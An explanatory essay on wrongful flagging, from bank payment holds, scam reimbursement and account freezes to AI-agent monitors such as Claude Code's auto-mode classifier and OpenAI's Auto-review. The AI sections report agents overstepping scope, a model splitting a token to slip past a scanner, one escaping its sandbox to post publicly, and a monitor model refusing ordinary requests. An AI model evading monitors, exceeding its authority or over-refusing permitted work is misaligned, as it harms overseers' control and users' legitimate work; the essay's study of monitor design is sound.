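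In August 2026 a federal judge rejected most of the bank's attempt to avoid a trial on claims by more than 100,000 Californians (Daily Journal, *Bank of America to face trial over California EDD debit card fraud*, 2026). They accuse the bank of failing to protect the cards and then cutting off people who reported theft. They are seeking punitive damages as well as triple damages under the 1978 Act (Altshuler Berzon, *Federal District Court Denies Bank of America's Summary Judgment Motion*, 2026). In January, another judge had allowed most claims in a similar Nevada case to proceed (Bloomberg Law, *BofA Stuck With Suit Over Nevada Prepaid Benefits-Card Program*, 2026).

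The bank argued in June that new evidence of benefits fraud made it impossible to try the California case as a class action, according to Law360's *In re Bank of America California Unemployment Benefits Litigation*. Criminals stole enormous sums from pandemic unemployment programmes, so some of the theft reports were probably false. But Regulation E already let the bank reject a false report after a reasonable investigation. Every valid report cost the bank money, which gave it a reason to find reports false, so a rule like this needs someone to check how the bank decides which thefts are real.

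### Delaying a suspicious payment in the UK

When a fraudster deceives a UK bank's customer into making a payment, the money often arrives within seconds, so the bank's best chance to help is before it sends the payment. Until October 2024, UK rules generally required banks to complete an accepted payment by the end of the next business day.

HM Treasury's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* allow a bank to delay a payment for longer if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer. The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the business day after it receives the order. It can then hold the payment only to contact the payer or someone else who can help it decide whether to make the payment, and only until the end of the fourth business day after it received the order. It must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it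 and anything they need to do, unless doing so would be unlawful.

The bank must also cover any charges and interest that the customer owes because of the delay, whether or not it eventually sends the payment. If a delayed credit card payment led to a £12 late fee and £3 of interest, the bank would owe £15. The customer doesn't have to show that the bank was careless, because the bank is liable even if it acted lawfully and its suspicion was reasonable, as the law firm TLT notes in *Legislative changes impacting payment account terms and processes*.

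This is one of the few rules that charge a flagger for a wrong hold without requiring a successful appeal, but it covers only part of the loss. It doesn't compensate a payer for lost time or a missed purchase, or a builder who can't pay staff because a client's payment is late. It also covers only delays. A bank that refuses a payment outright must normally give reasons too, but the new liability doesn't appear to apply, so refusing a payment could be cheaper for the bank than checking it carefully.

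### Reimbursing scam victims

In October 2024 the UK also began requiring banks and other payment firms to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) set a limit of £85,000 per claim. The victim's firm normally has to pay within five business days, and the firm that received the money covers half the cost. The victim's firm can deduct up to £100 and can refuse a customer who was too careless, but neither exception applies to people whose vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves.

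Under an earlier voluntary code, many banks reimbursed their own scammed customers, but the firm that held the criminal's account usually paid nothing. Splitting the cost between the two gave receiving firms a new reason to look for accounts that criminals use to collect stolen money.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the PSR commissioned to review the first year, found that the value of these scams was 21% lower than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Firms reimbursed 65% of the money lost, up from 54%. Because there was less fraud to reimburse, the total they paid to victims stayed about the same.

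PSR (2026) gives a higher reimbursement rate of 88% for the 18 months to March 2026, but that figure leaves out claims that firms consider ineligible. Of about 438,300 claims, only 301,500 were in scope. The rule doesn't cover payments abroad or to cryptocurrency exchanges, for example. Frontier Economics found that rates also varied by bank, from 21% to 94%, though some of the difference comes from how firms record claims. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims because it thought the customer had been careless, while others never used that exception.

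It's hard to know how much of the fall in fraud the rule caused, since it applied to every firm at once, leaving no comparison group. Frontier Economics takes the fact that fraud fell most at firms with the highest rates beforehand as evidence that the rule worked, but unusually high rates often fall anyway. The stronger evidence comes from interviews in which firms said they had invested in better controls because they would otherwise have to pay. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said its chief executive had ordered a review of its controls because of the new liability.

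There is little sign so far that customers have become careless or invented scams, which critics had also worried about. Firms rejected about 3% of claims by value for carelessness and 0.5% because the customer had lied about being a victim. Only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, though, so their behaviour could still change.

### Do the costs come back to customers?

Banks can pass on the cost of a liability rule by charging everyone more. Frontier Economics estimates that the UK policies cost firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for fraud prevention. Even if firms passed all of it on, each UK adult would pay about £1 a year, which is cheap insurance against losing one's savings.

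Blocked payments and closed accounts are a greater concern, because their costs fall on far fewer people. Suppose a bank suspects that a £1,000 payment is a scam. A wrong hold would cost the bank £10 in staff time and the customer the equivalent of £40 in inconvenience. If the bank must pay half the loss from a scam, holding the payment saves it money whenever the probability of a scam is above 10/510, or about 2%. The right threshold also counts the customer's inconvenience and the full £1,000 loss, which makes it 50/1,050, or about 5%. The bank therefore saves money by holding payments with a probability between about 2% and 5%, which it should let through.

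Making the sending bank pay the customer's full £40 would raise its threshold too far, to 9%, because it would bear the whole cost of a wrong hold but only half the cost of a scam. If it paid £15 and the receiving bank paid the other £25, the customer would lose nothing and the sending bank's threshold would be 5%. These figures are invented, but they show why a rule that splits the cost of scams should also split the cost of wrong holds.

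Firms' accounts suggest that the new liability led to more holds. In the technical report accompanying the review, Frontier Economics describes firms issuing more warnings, asking more questions, and delaying and freezing more payments. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before." Firms also reported checking new customers more strictly and closing more accounts that they suspected criminals were using. Some blocked payments to cryptocurrency exchanges because they were unsure whether the rule covered those payments. One firm accepted that "some customers may be debanked," but said it decided each case individually.

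Other evidence suggests the harm has been limited. The number of payments through the UK's main instant-payment system grew by 12% in the first year of the rule. Several larger banks said they hadn't materially changed how they accept or monitor customers. One firm said it had held more payments at first but now resolved them faster and flagged fewer genuine ones. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which hears complaints against banks, reported relatively few about delays.

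Frontier Economics concludes that the risk of firms closing innocent people's accounts is limited. That may be right, but firms didn't provide comparable data on how many payments they held, how many of those were genuine or how long the holds lasted. Growth in total payments wouldn't reveal a rise in wrong freezes affecting one customer in a thousand. Few complaints might mean only that people didn't know how to complain.

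The missing data make it harder to judge whether the policies were worthwhile. Before the rule took effect, the PSR predicted that delays and other inconvenience would cost consumers between £6 million and £25 million a year. Frontier Economics didn't estimate this cost, so the table adds the PSR's prediction to the review's figures.

| | Annual gain or loss |
|---|---|
| Fall in scams already measured | £73 million gain |
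| Extra costs for firms | £44–56 million loss |
| **Balance** | **£17–29 million gain** |
| Possible fall in scams that victims haven't yet reported | £18 million gain |
| Rise in international scams, if the policies caused all of it | £39 million loss |
| **Balance with both** | **£4 million loss to £8 million gain** |
| PSR's predicted cost of delays and inconvenience | £6–25 million loss |
| **Balance with all three** | **£29 million loss to £2 million gain** |

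The last balance is pessimistic. International scams might have grown even without the rule, and the rule might have kept domestic scams from growing. The balance also leaves out the distress that victims avoided. But it shows that wrong holds could determine whether the policies do more good than harm, so firms should have to report them.

The people most at risk may be those receiving money, since a firm now pays half the loss when stolen money goes into its customer's account. A student whose flatmates each send rent might look like someone moving stolen money. The 2024 rule on delays protects only payers, so its four-day limit and compensation for charges don't help someone whose bank freezes their account after money comes in. The PSR could extend similar protection to recipients when it reviews the scheme. It planned to begin a formal consultation in December 2026, according to its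 *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

### Closing accounts and keeping the reasons secret

The UK has also made it harder for banks to close accounts without explanation. For contracts made on or after 28 April 2026, a bank must normally give 90 days' notice instead of two months, with reasons specific enough for the customer to understand the decision (Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025)). The bank must also tell the customer about any right to complain to the ombudsman, according to CMS's *The Payment Services and Payment Accounts (Contract Termination) (Amendment) Regulations 2025/688*. There are exceptions, and contracts made before that date have only the older protection.

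Three months' notice of a closure gives an innocent customer time to open another account and redirect their wages. But notice doesn't help much if the bank has already frozen the money, and the bank may be unable to explain the freeze.

Money-laundering law is the main reason. UK bank staff who suspect that money comes from crime must report it to the National Crime Agency. If telling the customer about the report is likely to harm an investigation, doing so can be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. US banks can't tell the people involved that they have filed a suspicious activity report. These rules are meant to stop criminals from moving the money or destroying evidence.

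A UK bank that has reported a suspicion of money laundering needs the National Crime Agency's consent before it can move the money without risking prosecution. The agency has seven working days to refuse. If it does, the bank must usually wait another 31 days, and a court can extend that by about six months. Meanwhile, the customer can see that the account doesn't work but not why.

A report requires only suspicion, which English courts have described as a possibility that is more than fanciful. That could be far below the probability that would justify a long hold. Liability is also strongly one-sided, because bank staff risk prosecution for failing to report, while the law largely protects the bank from being sued over a report made in good faith.

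Even rich customers struggle to challenge holds. Jayesh Shah and his wife sued HSBC for more than $300 million, saying that the bank's delays to transfers in 2006 and its refusal to explain them had led the Zimbabwean authorities to seize their assets. In 2010 the Court of Appeal held that the bank could be required to prove that its suspicion was genuine. HSBC did so at trial and won in 2012. HSBC, the stronger party, bore the burden of proof, but it had to show only that its staff held a suspicion, not that the suspicion was correct.

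Secrecy also affects customers whom nobody has reported. If a bank explained in detail every hold that didn't involve a report, a customer who got no explanation could guess that they had been reported. Banks therefore have a reason to give vague answers to everyone.

Some protection is still possible without revealing a report. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 lets a UK bank lock only the amount it suspects and release the rest. If a customer has £2,000 and the bank suspects one £400 payment, the customer can keep using £1,600. The ombudsman can also examine evidence in confidence. A bank could pay a fixed sum for every long hold, whatever its cause, so the customer could cover a late bill without learning whether there had been a report. Banks already pay charges for delayed payments, whether or not they send the payments in the end.

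## AI-agent monitors: blocking an action or reviewing it afterwards

A bank that wrongly holds a payment leaves a person without the money, but a monitor that wrongly stops an AI agent first affects a program, which can often try something else within seconds. A company can therefore design its monitor so that most wrong flags hurt no one, but if it designs the monitor badly, they reach users, or customers who don't know that the monitor exists.

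An AI agent works in a loop. A language model reads the user's request and proposes an action, such as running a command or sending an email. Ordinary software carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. A coding agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times while fixing a bug.

A blocking monitor checks an action before it runs, much as HMRC at first suspended child benefit before asking families where they lived. A reviewing monitor checks the record after the action has run. This doesn't interrupt innocent work, but it can't prevent the first harm.

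### Who pays for the mistake

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refunds, and a blocking monitor wrongly stops a $60 refund. How much harm this does depends on what happens next.

| Who deals with the wrong flag | What it costs | Ability to contest |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, which looks up the receipt and tries again | Seconds of computing time | Gets the reason at once and can propose something else |
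| The employee supervising the agent | A minute and a broken train of thought | Can usually approve the refund |
| The shop's review team | Wages | Can overrule the monitor and have it fixed |
| Nobody, so the customer waits | $60, for days or for good | May not know there was a flag |

When a monitor misses a dangerous action, the harm falls on whoever owns the data or money involved, who is often not the person supervising the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. In one, a user said "cancel my job," and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to a colleague. In another, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and it tried to delete copies on the shared server, though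 the user may have meant only those on their own machine.

### How auto mode works

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for the user's approval before it ran commands or changed files. Auto mode replaces most of those requests with a classifier, a model that decides whether to allow or block each action. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

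Actions that only read or search run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run unchecked, because programmers can restore the files from version history. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the action before deciding.

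| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real "overeager" actions missed, out of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is an attempt to help that goes beyond what the user authorised. The second stage removes about 95% of the wrong blocks but misses roughly one more overeager action in ten. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a request to tidy up some proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the shared history of the code.

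When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer route and not to work around the block. Few benefit claimants get notice and specific reasons so quickly. But the agent can't argue its case, because the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions without the agent's explanations. Anthropic withheld these because it worried that a model could use them to persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. Only the user can contest the refusal, though the agent can change its plan. This division is sensible as long as the agent can do so easily.

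After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user for input. If the agent is running unattended, the run ends, and a wrong flag that would otherwise have required one retry can lose a night's work.

### Rare dangers and long sessions

A 0.4% error rate sounds negligible, but an agent takes many actions. If each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a wrong block, independently of the others, the chance of at least one in 500 checked actions is

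1 − 0.996⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The expected number is two. At the first stage's 8.5%, it would be more than 42, and users would probably turn the monitor off.

As with the hypothetical welfare agency's flags, most blocks can be wrong even if the monitor rarely blocks harmless actions. Suppose one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 actions, the monitor would block 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so about 83% of its blocks would be wrong.

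Companies can easily misread their own block counts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work. But if the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of safe actions, a session with 26 checked actions has a 10% chance of a block even if the agent never tries anything dangerous. Gusto would have to review a sample of the blocks to know whether they were correct.

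The rule about twenty blocks would also eventually stop any long enough run, because even a harmless agent would reach twenty wrong blocks after about 5,000 checked actions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, avoids this by counting only recent blocks. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, it stops after three blocks in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews.

The chance of three wrong blocks in a row is harder to estimate because wrong blocks aren't independent. An agent that has just been refused will often propose something similar, which the classifier may misread in the same way. If wrong blocks were independent, the chance that any three given actions would all be wrongly blocked would be about 1 in 16 million.

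### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the internet. Auto-review is a second agent that decides whether Codex may take an action outside the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with a snapshot of use inside OpenAI.

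| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Total | 10,000 |
| Stayed inside the sandbox, so needed no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

The user would have faced 720 questions under manual approval. With Auto-review the user faced three, so even if all seven refusals were wrong, four of them would have required only a retry.

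The refusals could all have been wrong. Trębacz and colleagues also compared Auto-review with users' own decisions and found that it approved 99.1% of the actions users had approved. If it refused 0.9% of harmless actions, it would refuse six or seven out of 720. But users sometimes approve things they shouldn't, so Auto-review was probably right in some of those disagreements. In tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review stopped 90.3% of overeager actions.

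Auto-review also handles a missing answer more carefully than Michigan's unemployment agency, which treated a missing reply as proof of fraud. If the reviewer runs out of time, Codex sends the agent a message saying that a timeout doesn't prove the action is unsafe.

In August, Anthropic stopped charging subscribers on its main individual and team plans for the computing costs of the classifier's checks. This probably helps safety as well as fairness, because users who pay extra for each check have a reason to turn checks off.

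### Approval fatigue

The traditional alternative is to ask the user, who seems best able to judge, about every risky action. But people stop reading the questions, a problem designers call approval fatigue.

Anthropic tested it with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command.

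| | Tester approved | Tester blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 800 | 137 |
| Classifier allowed | 110 | 6 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Asking a person as well as the classifier would have caught only six more. The testers blocked about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate didn't change.

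Anthropic sells the product that did better, and the testers had less at stake than programmers working on their own code. The test also covered only dangerous commands. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so interpreting the 89% also requires the rate of wrong blocks. Still, the drop during a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or growing habit.

Anthropic also notes that users approve 97% of permission requests, but this is weaker evidence that they aren't reading them. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, compared with 3% of individual requests, which is a better sign.

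Data from real sessions suggest the same. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have preferred manual approval for riskier work.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats the reviewer's attention as limited. Someone asked to review five actions a day may check each one carefully, but at 500 they may approve a dangerous action along with the rest. This part of the argument comes from modelling, not from watching people, but Anthropic's test supports it. Each wrong flag that reaches a user therefore takes up their time and makes them a little less likely to notice the next real danger.

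People also approve flagged actions for reasons other than fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages. In one version, a model flagged all seven for the user, and people still approved 46% of them. Some may simply have wanted the insurance. A user can reasonably approve an action that a monitor has correctly flagged as unauthorised.

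### Why an independent test found far more errors

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests and got much worse results than Anthropic had. The requests were to cancel jobs, restart services, or delete old files and branches. A typical one was to clean up a user's stale jobs in a range of ticket numbers that also included other people's jobs.

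| | Wrongly blocked | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own data | 0.4% | 17% |
| Stress test, actions the classifier checked | 31.9% | 70.3% |
| Stress test, all actions that changed something | 19.8% | 81.0% |

The main reason is the choice of cases. Anthropic measured wrong blocks on its staff's everyday work, most of which is plainly harmless. Ji and colleagues put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so almost every decision was close. They say the two sets of rates aren't directly comparable.

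Much of the remaining gap comes from actions that the classifier never evaluated. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 93 were file edits, which auto mode allows without a check, so all 51 out-of-scope edits went through. When the usual command for deleting stored files was missing, the agent often edited the file that listed them instead.

The classifier wrongly blocked 9.2% of permitted actions on low-impact systems and 34.8% on high-impact ones. The higher rate may be reasonable, since a lower threshold for blocking makes sense when a missed violation would do more damage. But it meant that a lot of permitted work was refused, including 13 of 40 service restarts.

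The classifier wrongly blocked a far larger share of permitted actions in this test than in Anthropic's data, but a smaller share of its blocks were wrong (22 of 49, or 45%, compared with 83% in the calculation above). More than half of the actions it checked were out of scope, so a block was more likely to be right. A company that reported only the share of its blocks that were correct would therefore make its monitor's performance on this test look better than its performance on Anthropic's data, despite the higher rate of wrongly blocked actions.

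### Telling the monitor what is allowed

Many of these errors occurred because nobody told the monitor the rule. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November with newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and with Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three monitors missed between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 such actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up, such as a rule that users could delete only their own files.

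The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying which owner, environment and component the task covered, and had the monitors judge the same actions again.

| | Missed before | Missed after | Wrongly blocked before | Wrongly blocked after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The extra sentence reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. When the agents repeated the tasks with the sentence included, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs, and the share of tasks that Claude Code completed correctly rose from 25% to 94%.

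Yang and colleagues took each sentence from the answer key, so these results are for a perfect rule, whereas real users leave things out. The tests also covered few actions, and the monitors are inconsistent. On three occasions, Claude Code's monitor missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions.

Asking users to write the rules would give them more work, and Yan's study suggests that many wouldn't do it. One group could set a standing rule of "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money and deleting things. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions. They then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, and stopped fewer such actions than people who had no rules. The deploying firm is better placed to write the rules once, for example one that lets agents delete only what their own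 user created.

The monitor can also look up facts before interrupting anyone. A command to cancel job 4812 doesn't show who owns the job, but the agent's earlier search results often do. In a common test procedure with the rules stated, monitors missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without those results and 4% with them. Showing the monitor more text gives an attacker more places to hide instructions for it, which is one reason Anthropic leaves the results out. Querying the system that records ownership directly would carry less of that risk.

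Sometimes the monitor still can't classify an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a monitor on two small, older models. With full records, the monitor prevented each model from completing four of 120 legitimate tasks. With partial records, blocking every action that the monitor couldn't classify reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%. A missing log entry is the firm's fault, so the firm should fix its logging or have its own staff check the action before refusing the user.

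### Reviewing the action afterwards

OpenAI relies heavily on review after the fact for the agents its own staff use. In May, OpenAI (2026) described what happens when its security software reports unusual activity on a computer running Codex. A second AI system reads the original request, the agent's actions, the approvals and the results. The security team uses its analysis to separate real problems from expected behaviour and harmless mistakes, so the programmer whose agent triggered the alert may never have to explain anything.

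Review can also find dangers that a check on each action would miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that got around a scanner that had blocked a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later, so no single step contained the whole token. OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that follows the entire session. This monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and later adjusted it to interrupt people less, but doesn't report how many pauses were mistaken.

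OpenAI set stricter rules in August for training and testing its most capable models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is wrong, they are expected to pause the activity.

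This default puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to continue, as the welfare agencies did. Here that party is OpenAI, whose staff can read the logs, question the engineers and restart the work. A wrong flag delays some research but doesn't leave anyone unable to pay rent. The weakness is that a harmful activity could continue for about an hour before the pause if the teams used both half-hours. Another OpenAI model took that long to find a way out of its sandbox.

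People can't read every alert at this scale. Suppose a firm's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags 0.4% of them. At five minutes each, those 4,000 false alarms would occupy about 42 full-time reviewers. If a second automated check cleared 95% of them, two or three people could handle the rest. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes such a sequence. Detectors that read the model's internal activity come first, then a model that reviews the record, then automated investigators, and finally people.

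The August system uses extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company wouldn't pass this cost directly to customers. OpenAI could still pass it on indirectly through later prices, but a small increase spread over many customers would do less harm than sending thousands of false alarms to individual users.

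Reviewing an agent's actions afterwards works only for actions the system records, and only if the agent can't interfere with the review. Rein and Kaufman (2026) spent three weeks testing the version of OpenAI's internal agent monitoring system in use in July and found several new vulnerabilities, which they describe in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

### When to block, and who can override

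Reviewing an action afterwards is enough when someone can undo the harm. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether they can be reversed and how much damage they could do. The break-even formula for thresholds can make this more exact.

As before, *p* is the probability of a breach (here, that the action is dangerous), *W* the cost of a wrong flag and *M* the cost of a miss. Let *r* be the share of *M* that later review would recover on average, taking into account the chance that nobody notices in time. Review then cuts the expected loss from letting the action run to *p*(1 − *r*)*M*, so blocking is better when

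*p* > *W* / [*W* + (1 − *r*)*M*].

If review can recover nothing (*r* = 0), this is the ordinary threshold. As *r* approaches 1, the threshold approaches 100%, and blocking is hardly ever justified. The table uses invented costs for an action that could destroy $5,000 worth of work.

| Cost of a wrong block | Nothing recoverable | 99% recoverable | 99.9% recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (the agent retries) | 0.002% | 0.2% | 2% |
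| $5 (the user has to step in) | 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| $200 (an overnight run fails) | 4% | 80% | 98% |

In the earlier calculation, 83% of blocks were wrong, so a blocked action had a 17% chance of being dangerous. In every column, that is high enough to justify a block that leads to a retry. It also justifies interrupting the user unless review could recover more than about 99.5% of the loss, and ending an overnight run unless review could recover more than about 80%. A firm can therefore make its monitor more acceptable without improving its accuracy, by keeping backups and making sure that a block leads to a retry.

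When an agent runs unattended, the monitor should set aside a suspect step for the user to decide on later and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Similarly, a bank can hold one suspect payment without freezing the rest of the customer's account.

The designer has to judge reversibility by what an action does, not by the tool the agent uses. Auto mode exempts project files because programmers can restore them, but in the stress test those files controlled running jobs and stored data. Disclosure is harder to reverse than deletion. During a contest to train a small language model quickly, the OpenAI model escaped its sandbox to post its results publicly on GitHub, a website for sharing code. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and they used it in later record-breaking entries. The harm was slight, but it would have been serious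 if the post had contained customers' medical records.

Someone also has to be able to overrule a wrong block. In Codex, a user can approve a refused action for a single retry. The approval doesn't cover similar actions, and Auto-review can still refuse the retry if the firm's policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. Claude Code's auto mode is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. A user who needs to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

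Whether the user should have the last word depends on who would bear the loss.

| | Harm can be undone | Harm can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| User owns what is at risk | Let it run and keep a record | Block, and let the user override |
| Someone else owns it | Let it run, tell the owner, and review it while it can still be undone | Block until the owner, or someone responsible for the owner's interests, approves |

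Users can agree to risk their own files, but not a colleague's. Current systems mostly ask the user in both cases, which leaves the decision to someone who wants the task finished and may lose nothing if it goes wrong. The procedure in the bottom right-hand cell will be slow, and a firm that applied it to every shared file would get little work done. It makes sense for production databases, other people's jobs and customers' data, where the firm can name someone to answer within an hour.

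The two cells on the left resemble provisional credit, because the person gets the benefit of the doubt at once and someone else carries the risk during the check. As with provisional credit, the time for undoing the harm may run out if review is slow. For example, if the system deletes backups after seven days, a reviewer who learns of a mistake on the tenth day can't use the backup to reverse it.

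### Customers whom an AI company refuses or suspends

AI companies also need to stop customers from misusing their models. A filter might block a request that looks like preparation for a cyberattack, or the company might suspend an account after several such requests. These measures will flag some security researchers, because finding a weakness to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it.

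A refusal can affect someone who has asked for nothing suspicious. Yang and colleagues replaced the model behind Claude Code's monitor with a stronger one, Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 refused all 197 requests that reached the monitor's second stage, apparently because of their wording. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, and wrong blocks in one set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134. In a live session, users would have seen ordinary tasks fail and might have blamed their own instructions.

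Refusing a request and suspending an account call for different safeguards. A refused customer can add context, rephrase the question or use another product, while a suspended customer may lose months of saved work and a tool their business depends on over one conversation. The company can limit the damage by switching off only the disputed ability, such as writing code that attacks other software, while the customer appeals. It should quote the request that caused the suspension, have a person read the whole conversation, and set a deadline after which the rest of the account reopens if nobody has decided. Full suspension before an appeal is reasonable when the suspected harm is severe and imminent, because an attacker could also make a convincing case for more time.

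A company could instead check customers in advance and loosen the filter for those who prove who they are and why they need to make sensitive requests. Such verified access helps honest experts, but its effect depends on what counts as proof. A security firm can supply a company registration, a client contract and a manager to vouch for its staff, while an independent researcher or a student may have none of these.

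Suppose a service has 1,000 honest security researchers, 600 employed by firms and 400 working alone, and 10 attackers. If 90% of the employees, 40% of the independents and none of the attackers get verified, 300 honest researchers remain under the strict filter, and 240 of them (80%) work alone. Attackers make up about 3% of the unverified group, compared with 1% of all users. The filter's flags on that group will be right more often, so the company may feel justified in making it stricter, even though the honest researchers there have only failed to produce the right documents. The most influential firms will also have less reason to complain.

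It is reasonable to trust organisations more than individuals, because a firm can sign a contract, discipline an employee and pay for damage. But criminals can steal a firm's login, so verification should never switch off monitoring altogether. The AI company could narrow the gap between organisations and individuals by accepting evidence that individuals have, such as published research, a record of reporting weaknesses responsibly, or a reference from someone it has already verified. It could also grant access for a single project that tests a system the researcher can show they own. This would require less trust than general access, and could be open to a student as easily as to a bank.

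## Finding the wrong flags that nobody appeals

If an AI company wrongly refuses a security researcher, the researcher may switch to another product, and the company may never learn of its mistake. Appeals come only from people who noticed the flag, understood it and were able to object, so a system can receive few appeals and still make many mistakes. Flaggers often treat a low number of appeals or complaints as a sign that their systems work, as HMRC did when auditors asked about its child benefit suspensions.

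### How appeals mislead

Suppose an agency flags 2,000 office workers and 2,000 shift workers, and half the flags in each group are wrong. Of the people wrongly flagged, 60% of the office workers appeal but only 10% of the shift workers do. Nobody who broke the rules appeals, and every appeal succeeds.

| | Office workers | Shift workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors on record after appeals | 600 | 100 |
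| Wrong flags that stand | 400 | 900 |
| Share of flags that appear to be right | 70% | 95% |

The agency made the same number of mistakes about each group, yet its system seems to work much better on shift workers, who lose more from it. The success rate of appeals doesn't reveal the problem, because it is 100% in both groups. The agency also can't correct its figures by adjusting for the different appeal rates, because it doesn't know how many of the people who didn't appeal were innocent.

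An agency that trusted these records could easily make things worse. If it put the appeal form behind a login and appeals halved, its recorded errors would fall from 700 to 350, and its managers might mistake this for an improvement. If it trained a model on past outcomes, flags on shift workers would look nearly always right in the training data, and the model would probably flag more of them. Platforms' reversal rates have the same weakness, because most users never complain.

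### Checks that don't depend on appeals

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Re-check a random sample of flags | The share of flags that are wrong, including those nobody contested | How many breaches the system misses |
| Check a random sample of unflagged cases | Missed breaches, and whether flags do better than chance | A precise figure when breaches are rare |
| Run the system without acting on it | Likely errors, before anyone loses money | Lost letters, or staff who defer to the flag |
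| Run a pilot with the rollout's exact process | Errors made by staff and letters as well as by the model | Problems in groups too small to measure |
| Count errors by group and by response | Who bears the errors, and whether silence hides them | Why the errors happen |

The hypothetical welfare agency in the first section made 6,500 flags, and 75% of them were wrong. If it picked 400 at random and investigated each one properly, it could estimate that share to within about 4 percentage points. The reviewers shouldn't know what the first caseworker decided, and they should try employers and public records before they trouble the claimant again.

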